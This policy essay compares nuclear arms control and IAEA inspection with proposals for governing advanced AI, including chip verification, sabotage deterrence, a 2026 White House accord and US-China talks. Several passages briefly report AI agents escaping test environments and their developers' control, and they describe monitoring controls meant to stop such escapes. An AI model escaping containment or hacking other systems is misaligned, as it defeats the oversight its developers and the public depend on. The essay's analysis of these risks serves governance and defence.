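If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120, ships 90 and ends with 526, then 4 kilograms are missing. The agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for a first bomb. Some of the gap may be measurement error, which becomes a serious problem at large plants. If a factory processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the error alone is

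8,000 × 0.01 = 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth

Inspectors therefore add cameras, seals and more frequent checks. They also wipe surfaces for dust. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) explains that bomb materials have distinctive signatures, so a tiny trace can expose secret work. All these methods depend on the fact that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without one of a few rare materials.

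Writing for Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, Afina and Lewis call the International Atomic Energy Agency extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. That is a large exception, because Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited, and the agency discovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. Until then, inspectors had mostly looked at what governments declared. Many countries have since agreed to wider inspections.

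The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish anyone. Its board can report a violator to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. In 2023 Afina and Lewis credited the agency with helping to hold back Iran "thus far". Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

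Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian translation of LaRoche and Panda's September 2026 essay in that magazine, gives other reasons why so few countries have the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan ended their programmes under American pressure. Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up largely because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil did so after becoming democracies. South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. These cases show that inspections were not enough by themselves. Inspections may still have helped, since a government is more likely to give up a weapon if it can find out whether its neighbour has done the same.

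### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons). It wanted the government to give long-term contracts and funding to leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

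In his order launching the Genesis Mission that November, President Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is connecting its laboratories' supercomputers to government scientific data so that AI systems can help with research on subjects such as fusion and new materials. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that agreed to take part.

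The 2024 recommendation and Genesis both aim for the Manhattan Project's speed, but neither adopts its government ownership. DuPont built and ran the plutonium factories at Hanford for a profit of one dollar, and the government owned them. Under the 2024 recommendation, the government would pay companies to build models that they could presumably keep. Under Genesis, the leading models remain privately owned.

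A state-owned AI project would let officials protect the model weights with military security and let elected leaders decide when to train or release a model. But China would take the project as a sign that the United States was trying to win outright, which might make China race harder. An agency told to build the most powerful AI would also be badly placed to regulate it. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

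### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI and UN Secretary-General António Guterres have both suggested an international agency for AI similar to the IAEA. LaRoche and Panda describe a related proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind. It is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would let only countries that regulate AI well enough at home own powerful chips.

Such plans overlook who the IAEA inspects. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026, with James McKeon) separates two jobs that people in AI often confuse. The IAEA checks that a country's civil nuclear programme stays civil. Arms control treaties let rival powers check each other's weapons, sometimes by stationing inspectors at missile factories and sometimes from a distance. The IAEA has never had the job of limiting the arsenals of the United States and China, because both are recognised nuclear powers. They are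 also the two leading countries in AI, so an agency with the IAEA's powers would be weakest where it mattered most. An agreement between them would have to look more like arms control.

Belfield's bargain also lacks a dividing line that helps nuclear inspectors. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, which cannot explode, while bombs typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. By contrast, the same AI chip can serve a hospital or help to train a dangerous model, so inspectors could check only how many chips somebody had in one place and what those chips were doing.

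### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of restraint, based on the threat of sabotage. They expect any great power to sabotage a rival's AI project before letting that rival gain permanent dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It might use a cyberattack to corrupt a training run or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. If each side knows this, neither should try for dominance. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it largely exists already.

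The comparison fails on timing. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can retaliate after an attack, so its threat does not depend on early warning. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. Suppose that a government has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a decisive project in time, a 60 per cent chance that its attack would work, and a 50 per cent chance of daring to try (all invented figures). The chance of stopping the project is then

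0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18, or 18 per cent

A determined rival might accept those odds. Hendrycks and his co-authors could fairly answer that the first figure is too low, because large data centres are easy to see and AI companies are easy to spy on. A government could also attack more than once. But a developer can keep copies of a half-trained model elsewhere and resume training from them, whereas a country that loses a reactor may need years to replace it.

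Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 did not end Iraq's nuclear effort, although LaRoche and Panda say that Israeli air strikes destroyed the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria. After the attack, Iraq put far more people to work on the secret uranium programme that the IAEA then missed. Iraq might have tried for a bomb anyway, but the attack made its next attempt harder to find. Threats against data centres could similarly encourage governments to hide them, which would remove the visibility that the strategy depends on.

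### Verification through chips

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that governments could reduce the problems of checking an AI treaty to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before, but only if they prepare. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing the chip owners' secrets. Governments would also need to set up a partial inspection system early, so that they could complete it quickly once they had the political will.

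Yonadav Shavit worked out a possible method in the same year. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine the records on a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show that they came from a permitted training run. If a forbidden run had used one in every hundred of a country's registered chips, checking 300 of them would probably expose it:

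1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95 per cent

The calculation fails if some chips are unregistered, because inspectors never sample them. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the policy on autonomous weapons, cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. They also expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually with the few firms that now dominate chipmaking. They think export controls can gain time but that a permanent lock is unrealistic.

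A threshold for AI would be bulky, at least today. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size that the withdrawn US export rule of 2025 used. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second does about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so the run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

Tens of thousands of chips, with the power supply to run them, are much harder to hide than 8 kilograms of plutonium. But the IAEA has used the 8-kilogram threshold since the 1970s, and the number of chips needed for a given AI ability falls over time. After four years at the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimated, an ability that had required tens of thousands of chips would require only about 500. Chip verification is therefore most useful for the largest new models and for a limited time after each new ability appears.

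### Four objections

The differences between AI and nuclear technology that Hatz collected come up in all these debates. People who want controls have replies to each, some stronger than others.

Private companies build AI, whereas governments built the bomb. The law can handle private ownership, as it has for nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licence, and the IAEA inspects power stations owned by private utilities in Japan. The 1954 Act is a much closer precedent for AI than the 1946 Act, because it regulated an industry instead of taking it over. Private ownership matters more politically than legally. Nobody was making a profit from atomic bombs in 1946, while AI companies have investors, customers and lobbyists who would lose money under strict controls.

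The second objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Horowitz and Kahn would rather adapt the bodies that already regulate aircraft, medicines and telecommunications. Afina and Lewis suggest staged releases with audits, as for medicines, and an international panel like the one on climate change. These proposals suit most uses of AI, but they do less about dangers that arise before anyone uses a model for a particular purpose, such as agents escaping during a test. Governments could leave ordinary uses to existing regulators and apply special rules only to the largest training runs.

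The weakest replies are to the objection that AI models can be copied, because a rule on training comes too late once a model's weights have been released or stolen. The IAEA faces a similar problem with knowledge, since it cannot make a country forget how to enrich uranium, but the country still needs uranium to enrich.

Finally, AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. In 2023 Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk and worried that fear of such a risk was drawing attention from harms already under way. LaRoche and Panda take the danger more seriously. They mention models that escaped from test environments but doubt that these incidents will create lasting political pressure, because they caused no large-scale damage and seem remote from most people's lives.

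### Whether 2026 resembles 1946

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe use the Baruch Plan to argue that a crisis can briefly make radical proposals respectable. Days after Hiroshima, according to The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, an American magazine editor published a call, headlined "One World or None", for a world body to take charge of the bomb. Ten months later, in the Baruch Plan, the US government offered on conditions to give up its monopoly on the bomb, which hardly anyone would have predicted in 1944.

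In some ways 2026 fits. After the summer's escapes, AI executives asked for outside evaluators and a slower pace, which most of them had previously resisted or ignored. The United States and China began talking again, having done little together on AI since agreeing in 2024 that humans must control decisions to fire nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported in May that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to start an official dialogue. Experts have also become bolder. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) argues for a détente based on AI arms control. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) answered the next month that AI could greatly amplify a state's power.

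Governments have offered much more modest measures in 2026. Truman's government proposed that an international body own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, whereas Trump has called his own approach to AI "self-policing". If there is now an opportunity for stronger controls, so far it has widened what people discuss more than what governments will do. It is too soon to be sure four months after the Hugging Face attack, since Congress took a year after Hiroshima to pass the Atomic Energy Act.

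That crisis also led to a strong domestic law in the United States within a year, but the IAEA took eleven more years and the Non-Proliferation Treaty more than twenty. This supports LaRoche and Panda's view that governments should regulate AI at home first, since a country acting alone can pass a law in the short time before the political opportunity ends.

### The accord and the dialogue

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of checks:

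- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them hacking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing, and leaves standards to regular meetings of the companies. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the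 force is to report on the risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

The talks with China have moved more slowly. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that future talks might cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to private groups. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but wants the United Nations to take the central role. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods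 for testing models before release, and described the warning channel as still being set up.

| | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | White House accord | US-China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Everyone in the United States | Six companies, by their own promise | Nobody, beyond a promise to talk |
| Who owns the technology | The Commission | The companies | Each country's companies and agencies |
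| Who checks | Government inspectors, under a congressional committee | Company staff, outside auditors and the board | Nobody |
| Penalty for a violation | Prison or, in the gravest cases, death | None | None |
| What it takes to leave | A new law | A company's decision | Either government's decision |

The middle rows offer the useful comparison, because an inspector who works for the public can report a problem that a company would rather not fix. Nobody needs to copy the whole 1946 column, since a monopoly on AI would be impractical and executing people for leaking a model would be monstrous. The accord could come much closer to public inspection if Congress turned its four layers into law, let a public body choose the auditors and fined companies that ignored them.

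A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better precedent for the dialogue than the Baruch Plan. Each side agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The agreement required no disarmament or inspections, but both sides knew what they had to report. In late September, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom, the AI channel had no start date, and it was unclear which incidents would trigger it or what information each side would share. The two governments could settle these points without trusting each other much. For instance, they could start by agreeing to report any AI agent that escapes its developer's control and reaches a computer in the other country.

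American and Chinese experts could also work on verification before anyone agrees to a treaty, as Panda and McKeon recommend. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but the Americans doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately and did not ratify it. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion there. The treaty came into force in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar trial at one data centre in each country, using a harmless model, to find out whether inspectors can tell what the chips did without learning how the model works.
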